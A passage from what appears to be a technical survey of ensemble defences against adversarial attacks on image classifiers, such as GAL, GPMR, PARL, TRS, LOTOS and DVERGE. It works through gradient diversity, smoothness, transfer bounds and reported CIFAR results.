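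This is 0.58 for three members and 0.45 for five. A step along the sum raises every member's loss at once, at about half the rate of a step aimed at that member alone. More generally, if every pair has the same cosine c, the sum makes a cosine of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)\,c}{N}}$$

with each gradient. Training three members from c = 0 to c = −0.4, most of the way to the limit, lowers this only from 0.58 to 0.26.

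These figures apply to a perturbation of limited total length. The factor 1/√N also holds approximately for a per-pixel budget if the gradients' entries behave like independent random draws of similar size. Suppose an attacker needs a budget of 2/255 to fool any one member, the members behave linearly, and their gradients are orthogonal. Fooling all of them with one perturbation takes about 3.5/255 for three members, 4.5/255 for five, and 8/255 for sixteen.

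### When members have no fooling direction in common

In *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, Adam and Speciel (2020) define an ideal *diversity condition*, under which no perturbation of any image lowers every member's confidence in the correct label at once. Lowering that confidence is the same as raising the usual classification loss. Because they treat each network as approximately linear near the image, the condition concerns the members' input gradients.

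A classical result in linear algebra, Gordan's theorem, gives the exact test. The members have no common first-order fooling direction if and only if some weighted average of their gradients is zero, where the weights are non-negative and sum to one:

$$\sum_i w_i\,g_i=0,\qquad w_i\ge0,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

Suppose some weighted average of the members' loss gradients g_i is zero. If a direction v raised every member's loss, then every product g_i·v would be positive, and so would their weighted average. But that average is the product of v with zero, which is zero, so no such v exists. Now suppose no weighted average of the gradients is zero, and take the one closest to zero. Every gradient has a positive product with that vector, so it is a common fooling direction.

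A regular simplex meets this condition, but so do many other arrangements, because the gradients need not be equally spaced. Three gradients in one plane at 0, 100 and 200 degrees satisfy it, although their GAL is 0.73 instead of the minimum of 0.60. Two opposite gradients and any third also satisfy it. All of these arrangements, including the simplex, are hard to reach because a zero average requires the gradients to be linearly dependent. A handful of gradients in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images will practically never be dependent by accident. Training has to make the average exactly zero at every image; otherwise, some direction raises all the losses.

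Adam and Speciel measure how far an ensemble is from this ideal with a *gradient diversity rating*, the share of all directions that lower every member's confidence, averaged over test images. Lower is better. A single network scores 0.5, as do any number of identical ones, because half of all directions go against a given gradient. For two members whose gradients are at an angle θ, the rating at one image is

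$$\frac{\pi-\theta}{2\pi}$$

which is 1/4 at right angles and 0 for opposite gradients. For three members it reaches zero exactly when the three pairwise angles add up to 360 degrees, as they do in the uneven example above (100 + 100 + 160). From five members on there is no direct formula, and Adam and Speciel suggest estimating the share from random directions.

There are two objections to pairwise cosine penalties like GAL. The first is that they force the members' gradients into a simplex when many other arrangements would do, which makes training harder than it needs to be. The second is that gradients in a simplex are almost at right angles to each other when the ensemble is large, and the gradients of separately trained networks are arguably at right angles already.

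Two networks' gradients can be roughly orthogonal and still let attacks transfer between them. Suppose a network behaves linearly and an attack along its own gradient fools it at a Euclidean length of 0.1. An attack along another network's gradient, at a cosine of 0.1 to the first, then fools it at a length of 1. A budget of 8/255 on every pixel value allows a length of up to 1.7. A cosine of 0.1 is an angle of 84 degrees, but it is very unlikely to arise by chance in 3,072 dimensions, where the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of only about 0.018.

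The rating also has a weakness as a measure of security, because it counts fooling directions and an attacker needs only one. The table compares the rating with security for orthogonal gradients.

| Members | Lowest possible average cosine | Share of directions that raise every loss | Cosine of the best common direction with each gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.00 | 1/4 | 0.71 |
| 3 | −0.50 | 1/8 | 0.58 |
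| 5 | −0.25 | 1/32 | 0.45 |
| 10 | −0.11 | 1/1,024 | 0.32 |

With ten members, a random perturbation would rarely raise every member's loss, but an attacker who can compute gradients can immediately find one that does. That perturbation is still about a third as effective against each member as one aimed at that member alone.

Adam and Speciel tested the rating on ensembles of three small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On each dataset, they trained three ensembles with a gradient penalty and two without, then made more by mixing members. Under white-box FGSM, PGD and a momentum attack, ensembles with a lower rating tended to be fooled less often. However, an attack counted as successful only if all three members gave the same wrong label, which is much harder than beating a vote. PGD was so effective that the trend was clear only at small budgets, and the PGD and momentum tests used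 only 500 images because computing power was limited. Adam and Speciel caution against comparing ensembles by the rating alone. Three copies of one adversarially trained network would get the worst possible rating, 0.5, but might well resist attack better than three ordinary networks rated 1/8.

### Why the gradients' lengths matter too

Dabouei and colleagues built the geometric limit into a penalty of their own, joint gradient phase and magnitude regularisation (GPMR). They work with the gradient of each member's score for the label it predicts. If N such gradients all have length l and every pair has the same cosine c, then a perturbation r that changes every score by at least δ must satisfy

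$$\lVert r\rVert\ge\frac{\delta}{l}\sqrt{\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\,c}}$$

The square root is the reciprocal of the joint cosine derived above. It is 1 for identical gradients and √N for orthogonal ones, and it grows without limit as c approaches −1/(N−1).

An attacker seldom has to change every member's answer, though. If three members have gradients of equal length, 120 degrees apart, no direction raises all three losses, but the direction midway between two of the gradients has a cosine of 0.5 with both. A perturbation in that direction fools two of the three members, and so wins a majority vote, once it is twice as long as the one needed to fool a single member, even though the third member becomes more certain of the correct label. For any odd number of members N in the ideal arrangement, the same calculation shows that the perturbation must be √(N+1) times as long as for a single member, or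 about 2.4 times for five members.

An ensemble that averages its members' outputs is better protected near the image, where equal and balanced gradients cancel and the average does not change to first order. The lengths have to match for this to work. If the three gradients have lengths 3, 1 and 1, their sum has length 2 and points along the longest, so an attacker can move the average by going after that member alone. GAL ignores length altogether. GPMR therefore has two terms, one for angles and one for lengths:

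$$L_{\text{div}}=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\Big(\cos(g_i,g_j)+\frac{1}{N-1}\Big)^2$$

$$L_{\text{eq}}=\frac1N\sum_i\Big(\lVert g_i\rVert-\frac1N\sum_j\lVert g_j\rVert\Big)^2$$

The length term makes the gradients equal, not short, so it does nothing to make an individual member more robust.

The team tested whether lengths matter in practice by attacking ensembles of ResNet-20s with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the ensemble's prediction. Without the length term, a successful attack fooled an average of 1.1 members out of three, or 1.4 out of four. With the term, an attacker had to fool more members. With both terms and four members, the smallest perturbation DeepFool found on CIFAR-10 was 2.5 times as long as the one needed for the most robust single member. The measured cosines were negative and close to the theoretical limit, though the gap widened as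 the ensemble grew.

Dabouei and colleagues then compared defences under white-box attack with three ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, averaging over ten runs. They used the mild PGD settings from the original tests of ADP.

| Attack | Ordinary | ADP | GAL | GPMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 93.1 | 93.2 | 90.8 | 92.8 |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 23.1 | 49.2 | 36.9 | 64.9 |
| PGD, ε = 0.02 | 7.5 | 31.6 | 21.5 | 49.2 |
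| Carlini–Wagner, c = 0.1 | 18.5 | 25.4 | 20.4 | 35.1 |

GPMR did best under every attack tested and reduced clean accuracy only slightly. It also improved accuracy on images with added random noise, which ADP had not done. GAL did worse than ADP, and its results under attack had a standard deviation of up to 6.3 points, compared with at most 0.2 for the other methods.

Their explanation for GAL's instability is only partly convincing. They argue that GAL drives every cosine towards −1, which three or more members cannot reach, but GAL has its minimum at the same simplex as GPMR. The difference is that GPMR stops pushing a pair apart once its cosine reaches −1/(N−1), while GAL keeps pushing every pair apart and relies on the other pairs to balance that push. The networks in this comparison also used ReLU, which Kariyappa and Qureshi had found to interfere with GAL, so GAL may be able to perform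 better than the table shows.

Bogun, Kostadinov and Borth (2022), in *Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries*, use the same log-sum-exp formula as GAL but compare members' *saliency maps*, which show how strongly each pixel affects a network's output for the correct class. They present this as a way to ignore predictions for incorrect classes. The method differs from GAL only if that output is the raw score, before the network converts scores to probabilities. If it is the probability p of the correct class, the cosines between members are identical, because the usual loss is −log p and its gradient is the gradient of p divided by −p. Bogun and colleagues report better results than earlier ensemble defences against medium and strong white-box attacks, and about equal results against black-box ones.

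### Comparing members layer by layer

All these penalties use only the gradient of the network's final output or loss. In *PARL*, Alam, Datta and colleagues (2021) reason that this gradient depends on every earlier layer, and they try to make the members differ in those layers too. They start with a CIFAR-10 picture of a frog, for which two networks that differed only in their random starting weights had gradients pointing in almost the same direction. This example counts against the idea that separately trained networks already have orthogonal gradients.

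Their pairwise adversarially robust loss (PARL) works as follows for one training image:

1. For each chosen layer of each member, add up all the numbers the layer outputs.
2. Compute the gradient of that sum with respect to the image's pixels.
3. For every pair of members, take the cosine between their gradients at the same layer, and add these cosines over the chosen layers.
4. Average the result over the training images, multiply it by a weight (0.5 in the experiments), and add it to the members' classification losses.

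Each member's gradients serve for all the pairs it belongs to, which keeps the cost down.

PARL's penalty controls fooling directions less directly than GAL does, because later layers can undo the difference it creates. Suppose a layer has two outputs. In one member, their gradients are a and b, so their sum has gradient a + b. In the other, the gradients are a and −b, so the sum has gradient a − b. If a and b are perpendicular and equally long, a + b and a − b are also perpendicular, and PARL treats the layers as fully different. But if later layers in the second member reverse the sign of this layer's second output, both members end up with the gradient a + b and the same fooling direction. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether PARL works.

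Alam and colleagues trained three ResNet-20s and constrained the first seven convolutional layers. They attacked these models with adversarial examples computed on a separate ensemble of three ResNet-20s, using 1,000 test images and averaging over three runs. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.07, more than twice the usual perturbation limit. BIM is an iterated form of FGSM, and MIM is BIM with momentum.

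| Ensemble | Clean | FGSM | BIM | MIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.11 | 21.87 | 7.47 | 7.27 | 1.57 |
| ADP | 92.99 | 23.53 | 8.13 | 7.53 | 3.08 |
| GAL | 91.22 | 22.80 | 9.30 | 8.33 | 7.64 |
| DVERGE | 91.73 | 28.88 | 11.78 | 10.55 | 9.68 |
| PARL | 91.09 | 28.37 | 20.80 | 16.17 | 15.65 |

PARL classified ten times as many images correctly under PGD as the ordinary ensemble, but its clean accuracy was two points lower. Its 15.65% accuracy under PGD is still very low, since giving every image the same label would score 10%. The result is more impressive on CIFAR-100, where giving every image the same label would score 1%. Accuracy under PGD rose from 5.39% to 21.49%, while clean accuracy fell from 70.88% to 67.52%.

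Constraining more layers markedly improved robustness to transferred attacks but lowered clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 92.45% with three constrained layers, 91.18% with five and 91.09% with seven. Alam and colleagues also found that the members' internal representations became less similar, especially in the early layers, where they had applied the penalty. However, the method does not guarantee that the members' final gradients differ.

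*Guardian of the Ensembles* (Shukla, Dalui and colleagues, 2025) changes the method by comparing the layers' outputs and their gradients with respect to the network's parameters instead of the pixels. Because a parameter gradient is not a direction in which an image can be altered, the penalty no longer acts on the fooling directions directly. It makes the members compute different things, which is meant to give them different fooling directions as a result. The paper adds tests on WideResNet28-10, a much larger network than ResNet-20, and reports a 24.8% increase in robust accuracy over the best earlier method at ε = 0.07, again under black-box transfer attacks, with similar clean accuracy. The position of the constrained layers matters as well as their number. Of three ResNet-20 ensembles with five constrained layers each, the one with layers from the middle of the network was the most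 robust, the one with early layers had the best clean accuracy, and the one with late layers did worst on both. *LOTOS* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2025) also works layer by layer, making corresponding layers of different members orthogonal to each other.

Neither version of PARL protects much against an attacker who has the ensemble's parameters. Alam and colleagues found only a marginal advantage over the other ensembles under white-box attack on CIFAR-10, and call the remaining robustness "still quite low". They attribute this to the method being designed to spread out the members' weaknesses, not remove them, and suggest combining it with adversarial training. Chen, Kong and colleagues (2024) argue that the spread of input gradients correlates only weakly with robustness.

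## Are different fooling directions enough?

Penalties such as GAL compare the members' gradients at the training images. An attack can move an image anywhere within the perturbation budget, and each member's gradient there may point in a different direction than it did at the original image.

### How attacks get past orthogonal gradients

An ensemble might have two members whose losses depend on two coordinates of the image, a and b. Member A's loss is a, and member B's is b + 2a². At the original image, where a and b are both 0, the gradients are at right angles, so an attack on A moves along a and at first barely changes B's loss. But after the attack has moved a distance of 0.5, the cosine between the two gradients is 0.89, and both losses have risen by 0.5. In general, if B's gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, a perturbation of length η at right angles to B's gradient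 at the original image can raise B's loss by up to βη²/2. This bound is negligible very near the image, but it quadruples when the distance doubles.

Even orthogonal gradients at nearly every possible input would not guarantee that two members resist the same perturbation. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *TRS* that members with such gradients can have *decision boundaries*, the surfaces where their predicted labels change, that are arbitrarily close together. For example, two boundaries could zigzag along the same line at 45 degrees, with teeth of height h, so that one rises wherever the other falls. Their gradients would be at right angles except at the corners. But the boundaries would never be more than h apart, and a perturbation that extends past both sets of teeth would fool both members.

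Fine teeth require gradients that turn quickly. If the gradients have length 1 and the teeth are 0.01 high, each gradient changes by √2 over a distance of 0.01, a rate of about 141. Limiting this rate rules out boundaries with such fine teeth.

### A bound on transfer

Transferability reduced smooth training (TRS) builds on an attempt to bound transfer mathematically. Yang, Li and colleagues use two properties of a pair of members, F and G:

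- The *gradient similarity* S̄ is the largest cosine between their input gradients, over all inputs and labels.
- A member is *β-smooth* if its gradients at any two inputs differ by at most β times the distance between the inputs. A smaller β means a smoother member, and β = 0 means that its loss is linear.

They count an attack as transferring if both members classify the original image correctly and both misclassify the altered one. For perturbations of Euclidean length up to η, they prove that

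$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\le\frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min}-\eta B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+\bar S}{2}}\right)-\beta\eta^2}$$

Here ξ is a member's average loss on clean images, and B is the maximum length of an input gradient. ℓ_min is the smallest loss either member has for a wrong label on any clean image, so it is large when both members give every wrong label a low probability.

To fool both members, a perturbation must make the correct label's loss higher than some wrong label's loss in each of them. No direction can be close to both gradients unless the gradients are close to each other. The direction that best aligns with both has a cosine of √((1+S̄)/2) with each, which is the two-member case of the joint cosine in the previous section. In at least one member, the correct label's loss therefore rises by at most ηB√((1+S̄)/2) + βη²/2, where the second term accounts for curvature. The wrong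 label's loss can fall by at most ηB + βη²/2, and the ηB term gives the 1 in the bracket.

If the attack still succeeds, that member's loss on the clean image must have been at least as large as the denominator, which is rare for a well-trained member. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average ξ is at least d with probability at most ξ/d. Adding the probabilities for the two members gives the bound.

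With ξ = 0.05 for each member, ℓ_min = 5, η = 0.5, B = 2 and β = 2, the bound is 4.0% for identical gradients and 3.6% for orthogonal ones. Raising β to 10 increases the bound for orthogonal gradients to 12.6%. The cosine has little effect because making identical gradients orthogonal lowers the bracket only from 2 to 1.71. Shortening every gradient by 15% would lower the bound by about as much.

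The bound applies only while the denominator is positive, so it covers only short perturbations. At the usual budget, which allows perturbations up to 1.74 long, B and β would have to add up to less than about 1.7 for the bound to apply, assuming ℓ_min = 5 and orthogonal gradients. The other assumptions are also hard to meet. If a member gives a wrong label a probability of 0.9 on one clean image, ℓ_min is at most 0.11. Networks with ReLU activations have no finite β, because their gradients jump wherever a unit switches on or off. The theorem helps identify which quantities matter, but it does not guarantee low transfer between real networks.

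A companion theorem gives a lower bound, roughly of the form

$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\ge C-k\sqrt{1-\underline S}$$

where S̲ is the smallest cosine between the two gradients at any input. The constants C and k depend on the members' error rates, their smoothness and how often the attack fools the first member. Smoother members have a larger C and a smaller k. Smoothness therefore has opposite effects on the two bounds: it limits transfer between members with different gradients, but makes transfer more certain between members with similar ones. The lower bound is very loose. It guarantees nothing even for two identical networks, between which every attack transfers.

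### The training loss

For each pair of members, TRS adds two penalties to the usual classification loss:

$$\lambda_a\,\big|\cos(g_F,g_G)\big|+\lambda_b\max_{\lVert\hat x-x\rVert_\infty\le\delta}\Big(\lVert\nabla\ell_F(\hat x)\rVert+\lVert\nabla\ell_G(\hat x)\rVert\Big)$$

The first penalty in TRS is the absolute value of the cosine between the members' gradients at the training image x. Yang, Li and colleagues use the absolute value because a cosine of −1 would make the members contradict each other. The penalty therefore pushes the gradients toward right angles. This still leaves an attacker a direction that fools all the members, and it loses the extra protection that gradients would provide if they cancelled.

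For the second penalty, TRS searches near the image for the point x̂ where the two gradients have the greatest total length, and shortens them there. No pixel value of x̂ may differ from the image's by more than δ. The search takes six PGD steps of δ/3 each, and δ grows steadily during training. TRS penalises the gradients' length as a substitute for β, which is hard to penalise directly. Shorter gradients also protect each member directly, whether or not the members differ. If a member's gradient is never longer than G in the region around an image, a perturbation of length η within that region can raise the loss by at most Gη, however the gradient's direction changes.

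### What each penalty contributes

Yang, Li and colleagues used several versions of the method to train ensembles of ResNet-20 networks. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under white-box attack, with 50 steps for PGD. A dash marks a combination they did not report.

| Attack | Cosine penalty only | Cosine, plus gradient length at the image | Length search only | Full TRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
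| FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 56.1 | 35.8 | – | 44.2 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.04 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 9.3 | 24.9 |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 0.0 | 15.7 | – | 50.5 |
| PGD, ε = 0.02 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 13.8 | 15.1 |
| Carlini–Wagner (stronger setting) | 17.6 | 30.7 | 43.0 | 58.1 |

When the ensemble was trained with only the cosine penalty, PGD at ε = 0.01 fooled it on practically every image. Those altered images also lie within the larger budget of 0.02, so the ensemble's robust accuracy at 0.02 must be about zero too. Yet FGSM at 0.02 left 56.1% of images correctly classified. Adversarial examples existed, so FGSM must have failed because the gradient at the original image was a poor guide to the loss further away, which points to gradient masking. A single-step attack like FGSM does less damage than a multi-step attack like PGD on most networks, and full TRS also shows a gap between them at ε = 0.02, but PGD still leaves 15.1%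 of images correctly classified under full TRS.

Penalising the length of the gradients only at the image itself raised accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.01 to 15.7%. Searching the image's neighbourhood for the longest gradients and penalising those raised it to 50.5%. When Yang, Li and colleagues ran PGD for 1,000 steps instead of 50, TRS's accuracy was still 50.2%, so its result does not depend on stopping the attack early.

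Most of this robustness against PGD comes from the search. At ε = 0.02, accuracy was 13.8% with the search alone and 15.1% with the cosine penalty added. This 1.3-point gain may not be reliable, because ten repetitions of the attack on a TRS ensemble gave accuracies from 14.8% to 15.8%, and that range doesn't include any variation between training runs. The cosine penalty helped much more against the Carlini–Wagner attack, raising accuracy from 43.0% to 58.1%.

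TRS lowered clean accuracy to 86.7%, from 94.1% for an ordinary ensemble, and each training epoch takes about nine times as long as with GAL. But it did well against black-box transfer attacks. Yang, Li and colleagues tried 18 of them on each image and counted the image as misclassified if any one succeeded. At ε = 0.03, TRS kept 65.8% accuracy, compared with 39.1% for GAL and 0.0% for the ordinary ensemble. The white-box PGD tests stop at ε = 0.02, below the usual perturbation limit, and TRS already misclassified most images at that level.

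### Penalising curvature directly

TRS shortens gradients in order to stop them turning. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble Adversarial Defense via Integration of Multiple Dispersed Low Curvature Models*, penalise the turning itself. They start from an earlier result that approximates the loss near an image with a quadratic. If an attack must raise the loss by c to cause an error, the shortest successful perturbation δ* satisfies

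$$\lVert\delta^*\rVert\ge\frac{c}{\lVert\nabla L\rVert}-\frac{2\nu c^2}{\lVert\nabla L\rVert^3}$$

where ν is the greatest upward curvature of the loss at the image. With c = 1 and a gradient of length 4, the attacker needs a length of at least 0.25 if ν = 0. If ν = 4, the guarantee drops to 0.125.

Computing all the curvatures of a network would be very expensive, so the method estimates one of them for each member:

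1. It computes the input gradient at the training image.
2. It takes a short step in the direction given by the gradient's signs and computes the gradient again.
3. It penalises the squared length of the difference between the two gradients.

A second penalty takes the cosine between these differences for each pair of members. It is meant to give the members different weaknesses, but it compares how their gradients change, not the gradients themselves. Two members with the same fooling direction at the image could therefore have a low penalty if their gradients changed in different ways.

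Zhao and colleagues trained three ResNet-18 networks, which are larger than the ResNet-20s used for TRS. The table shows white-box accuracy on CIFAR-100. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Attack | Ordinary | Spreading penalty only | Curvature penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 17.2 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 64.5 |
| PGD, ε = 0.02 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 29.8 | 34.4 |
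| APGD, ε = 0.01 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 40.1 | 46.7 |
| APGD, ε = 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 7.3 | 11.4 |

As in TRS, smoothness accounts for most of the gain in robustness, and diversity adds a few points. The spreading penalty helps more when the members are smooth than when they are not, which fits the theory behind TRS that gradients that turn slowly stay different over a longer distance. Clean accuracy fell from 80.5% to 76.7%. Zhao and colleagues did not compare their method with TRS, and the networks and datasets differ, so these figures do not show which method is better.

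They also measured how often members misclassified adversarial examples that PGD had made on another member. On CIFAR-100 at ε = 0.01, the average error rate was 41.5% in an ordinary ensemble and 21.5% in their low-curvature ensemble. It was 50.8% in an ensemble trained with dispersed ensemble gradients (DEG), an earlier method that spreads the members' input gradients. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, DEG had the lowest rate at ε = 0.01, with 19.6% compared with 30.0% for the ordinary ensemble and 21.7% for the low-curvature one. At ε = 0.04, DEG did worse than the ordinary ensemble on both datasets. Spreading gradients can therefore reduce transfer for small perturbations but fail for larger ones, though on CIFAR-100 it failed even for the small ones.

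### Do smoother members share more weaknesses?

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues limited how steeply each network could respond to its input, and found that adversarial examples then transferred more often between members. This appears to be the opposite of the claim behind TRS.

The two papers define smoothness differently. In TRS, β limits how fast the gradient changes. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues limit the *Lipschitz constant*, the most a function can change per unit of distance. A steep straight line has a large Lipschitz constant but β = 0, while the ripple 0.01·sin(100x) has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but β = 100. The difference matters less in practice because TRS also penalises steepness.

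To limit steepness, the team capped each layer's *spectral norm*, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a change in its input. The product of these factors limits how much a network built from such layers can stretch a change. The team trained ensembles of three ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with different caps. As the cap fell, individual members became more robust, but the transfer rate between them rose.

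Part of the disagreement comes from how each paper measures transfer. TRS uses the share of all images on which the attack fools both members. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues take only the images on which the attack fools the first member and measure how often it also fools the second. Suppose an attack on an ordinary network succeeds on 90% of images and half of these successes transfer. It then fools both members on 45% of images. If an attack on a smoother network succeeds on only 40% of images but three quarters of the successes transfer, it fools both members on 30%. Transfer is higher for the smoother network by the second measure but lower by the first.

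The theoretical argument for the rise is weak. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues prove that if both members' losses have Lipschitz constant L, then on images attacked with a perturbation of length up to η, the average losses differ by at most 2Lη more than they do on clean images. A small L therefore limits how much an attack can widen this gap, but the gap may stay small because the attack fools neither member. They present the link to transfer as a conjecture and rely on experiments to support it.

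The black-box tests give clearer evidence of shared weaknesses. In tests without batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals and makes the cap less exact, an ensemble with a cap of 1 kept 39.0% accuracy against attacks made on an ordinary substitute network, while an ordinary ensemble kept 19.3%. When the attacker used a substitute with the same cap, the capped ensemble kept only 13.9% and the ordinary ensemble 13.6%.

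These findings are consistent with the theory behind TRS. Its lower bound implies that smoothing makes adversarial inputs more certain to transfer between members with similar gradients, and capping doesn't make the gradients differ. Capping may even make them more alike, since it leaves each network fewer ways to fit the data. The members therefore need to be both smoothed and separated.

More transfer can also be useful. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) uses it to make a trained network behave as if it had never been trained on certain images. The method trains the network further on adversarial examples of those images, and works better when the examples would also fool a network retrained without the images.

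### Separating what the layers stretch most

Layer-wise orthogonalisation (LOTOS), the remedy that Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues propose, keeps the cap and makes corresponding layers of different members sensitive to different directions. Let the matrices A and B describe the same layer in two members, and let v_A and v_B be the directions that each stretches most. The penalty is

$$\max\big(\lVert A v_B\rVert-m,\,0\big)+\max\big(\lVert B v_A\rVert-m,\,0\big)$$

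It discourages each layer from stretching the other's most sensitive direction by more than an allowance m. Most experiments used a cap of 1 and m = 0.8, so if one layer leaves a direction at full length, the other should shorten it by at least 20%. Lower values of m reduced transfer further but made the individual members less accurate and less robust.

Each layer has many sensitive directions, but penalising one appears to be enough. Penalising 15 improved the transfer rate by less than one percentage point, and penalising 20 made it worse. A possible reason, based on a theorem in the paper, is that directions next to the most sensitive one in a convolutional layer behave similarly, so the penalty should affect them too. The experiment is better evidence than the theorem, which covers only layers with one input and one output channel and is weak for small images. For a 3 × 3 filter on a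 32 × 32 image, with squared filter weights that add up to 0.5, the theorem's limit on stretching exceeds the cap of 1 after about eight of the 1,024 directions.

Applying the penalty to the first layer alone reduced transfer about as much as applying it to every convolutional layer. The first layer acts directly on the pixels, so an attacker can change the image along its most sensitive directions. Penalizing only the first layer also lets LOTOS work on members with different architectures, whose later layers do not correspond. Replacing the most sensitive directions with random ones removed nearly all of the benefit.

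The table shows results for three ResNet-18s with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10. The attacks are 50-step PGD computed on separate networks, and half of them are capped. The team used white-box attacks only to measure transfer between members, so these results do not cover an attacker with access to the whole ensemble.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transferred attack |
|---|---|---|
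| Ordinary | 95.3 | 30.3 |
| Cap only | 94.7 | 35.2 |
| LOTOS | 94.6 | 36.3 |
| TRS | 94.4 | 30.8 |
| TRS with cap | 94.1 | 35.9 |
| TRS with LOTOS | 92.7 | 41.5 |

LOTOS gained six points over ordinary training, but the cap accounts for 4.9 of them, and the remaining 1.1 are about the size of the variation between runs. When combined with TRS, the orthogonality penalty added 5.6 points beyond the cap. On CIFAR-100, the same combination added 4.4 points but reduced clean accuracy from 72.9% to 67.2%.

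TRS on its own barely improved on ordinary training here, a much smaller gain than in the original experiments. The team used TRS's default settings on larger networks without tuning them. Clean accuracy also hardly fell, compared with a drop of more than seven points in the original experiments, so the penalties may have been too weak for these networks.

Larger ensembles give stronger evidence that LOTOS makes members different. In another black-box test on CIFAR-10, the team compared single networks with ensembles of three and nine:

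| Training | One network | Three members | Nine members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.1 | 16.4 | 17.0 |
| Cap only | 26.2 | 26.4 | 27.5 |
| LOTOS | – | 32.2 | 45.1 |

Adding members hardly helped the ordinary and capped ensembles, which is what we would expect if the same attacks fooled nearly all of their members. With LOTOS, going from three members to nine added 12.9 points.

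## What happens when members are trained on each other's weaknesses?

GAL, TRS and LOTOS all penalise some measure of how alike two members are. DVERGE instead trains each member on images altered to fool the others, so that an attack on one member's weakness should leave the rest unaffected.

### Building an image around one member's weakness

DVERGE needs two training images. The *source* x_s, with label y_s, supplies the appearance. The *target* x, with label y, supplies a response inside the network that the altered image must reproduce. For member i and one of its hidden layers l, Yang and colleagues solve

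$$x'_{i,l}(x,x_s)=\arg\min_z\ \lVert f_i^l(z)-f_i^l(x)\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert z-x_s\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

where f_i^l(z) is the layer's output for image z, before the activation function. They call this *distillation*. It uses PGD with momentum, in ten steps of ε/10. The ε here is a training setting, which we can call the distillation budget to keep it apart from the budget of a later attack.

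A person still sees the source image in the distilled one. But the member's later layers receive nearly the same signal as they would from the target image, so the member tends to give the target's label. Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on similar images with the wrong labels, whereas DVERGE uses the source image's label, which is the one a person would give.

### From a diversity measure to a usable loss

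Distilled images give a fairly direct measure of shared weakness. DVERGE shows member i's image to member j and checks whether j gives the target's label too:

$$d(f_i,f_j)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal L_j\big(x'_{i,l},\,y\big)+\mathcal L_i\big(x'_{j,l},\,y\big)\Big]$$

L_j is the cross-entropy loss of member j, and the average is over random sources, targets and layers. If j gives the target's label a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11 and the two members share the weakness. At a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6. The measure needs only images, so the members can have different architectures.

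Subtracting α times this diversity from the classification loss could make clean accuracy collapse, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. Lowering the probability of the target's label from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds another 4.6 to the diversity, so training could keep reducing the loss this way while accuracy fell. The measure also doesn't specify which label should replace the target's. If the source is a truck and the target a frog, a member that predicts "deer" scores as well as one that predicts "truck".

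Yang and colleagues therefore train each member towards the source's label:

$$\min_{f_i}\ \mathbb{E}\sum_{j\ne i}\mathcal L_i\big(x'_{j,l}(x,x_s),\,y_s\big)$$

This loss cannot fall below zero, and lowering it also raises the original measure. For example, a member that gives the source's label a probability of 0.99 has at most 0.01 left for the target's label, so its loss for the target's label is at least 4.6. An intermediate version kept a separate loss on clean images. The final version drops it because a distilled image is so close to its source that learning to classify one helps with the other.

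### One step with three members

Yang and colleagues first train all members in the ordinary way, so that the hidden layers respond to something useful. (Starting from untrained members gave slightly worse results.) In each epoch, DVERGE then picks one layer at random from the 20 in a ResNet-20 and uses it for every batch. Take members A, B and C, a truck as the source, a frog as the target, and layer 7:

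1. DVERGE alters the truck for A. Ten steps of 0.007, with no pixel value ending more than 0.07 from the original, bring A's seventh-layer output close to its output for the frog.
2. It does the same for B and for C, starting again from the original truck. There are now three pictures of one truck, each with its own perturbation.
3. A takes one training step on the trucks altered for B and C, both labelled "truck".
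4. B takes a step on the trucks altered for A and C, and C on those altered for A and B.

The next batch brings new pairs of images, distilled from the updated members.

Suppose A gives "truck" a probability of 0.2 on B's picture and 0.6 on C's. Its loss is −log 0.2 − log 0.6 = 2.12. Cross-entropy pushes the "truck" score up in proportion to the probability still missing, which is 0.8 on B's picture and 0.4 on C's, so the step mostly makes A less sensitive to whatever changed in B's picture. A does not train on its own picture, so nothing in this step trains it to remove its own weakness.

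If all three members rely on the same faint frog pattern, that pattern tends to appear in all three altered trucks, so every member is trained to ignore it. Once only A still relies on it, only B and C train against it, so A can keep using it.

The members can also be paths through a single network. *Ensemble-in-One* (2021) gives every layer two alternative versions and applies the same cross-training to different paths through them. A ResNet-20 then has about two million (2²¹) possible paths.

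### How this differs from adversarial training

In adversarial training, A would learn from attacks on A itself, so it would have to stop using any pattern an attacker can reverse, even one that no other member uses. This lowers clean accuracy a lot. With three ResNet-20s, Yang and colleagues report 91.3% for DVERGE and 77.2% for adversarial training.

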